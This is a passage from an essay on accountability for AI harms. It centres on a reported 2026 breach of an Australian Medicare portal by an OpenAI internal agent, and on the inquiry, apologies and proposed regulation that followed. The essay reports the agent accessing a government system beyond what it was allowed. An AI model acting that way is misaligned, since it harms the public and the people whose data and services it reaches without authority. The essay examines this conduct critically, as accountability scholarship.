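The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It told the agency in charge of the portal on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff didn't notice the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach for nine days.

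The public demands for an explanation went to people. An Australian parliamentary inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman did not attend. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and answered instead (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

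OpenAI had already apologised for the breach and for its response to it. It explained that the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). This partly explains the breach, but it doesn't justify letting a model without those safeguards reach government websites. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI added that it intended to "take accountability" partly by helping to develop ways for AI developers and governments to disclose such incidents. That may be useful, but on Bovens's definition an actor can't make itself accountable, because the forum has to be able to judge it.

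The agent might have been able to explain why it turned to the Medicare portal, and investigators would have good reason to ask it or study its records. But it could not have explained why OpenAI gave it so few safeguards, or why the company took four weeks to send an email about a breach it had already documented. The agent had no part in those decisions, so the inquiry would still have needed to ask Kwon most of its questions, even if the agent had been honest and articulate.

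The government also had to answer, as Duff asks of anyone who calls others to answer. At a senator's request, it released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, including those that revealed its own delays.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government plans a regulator that could impose large penalties on AI companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. A government review also suggested a new offence for companies that develop a model that does harm and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

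Several Australian experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. When a journalist asked the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whether the company had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly. Under the suggested offence, a company that had taken reasonable steps could escape conviction. If Kiener is right, it would still owe an explanation to the people its agent had harmed.
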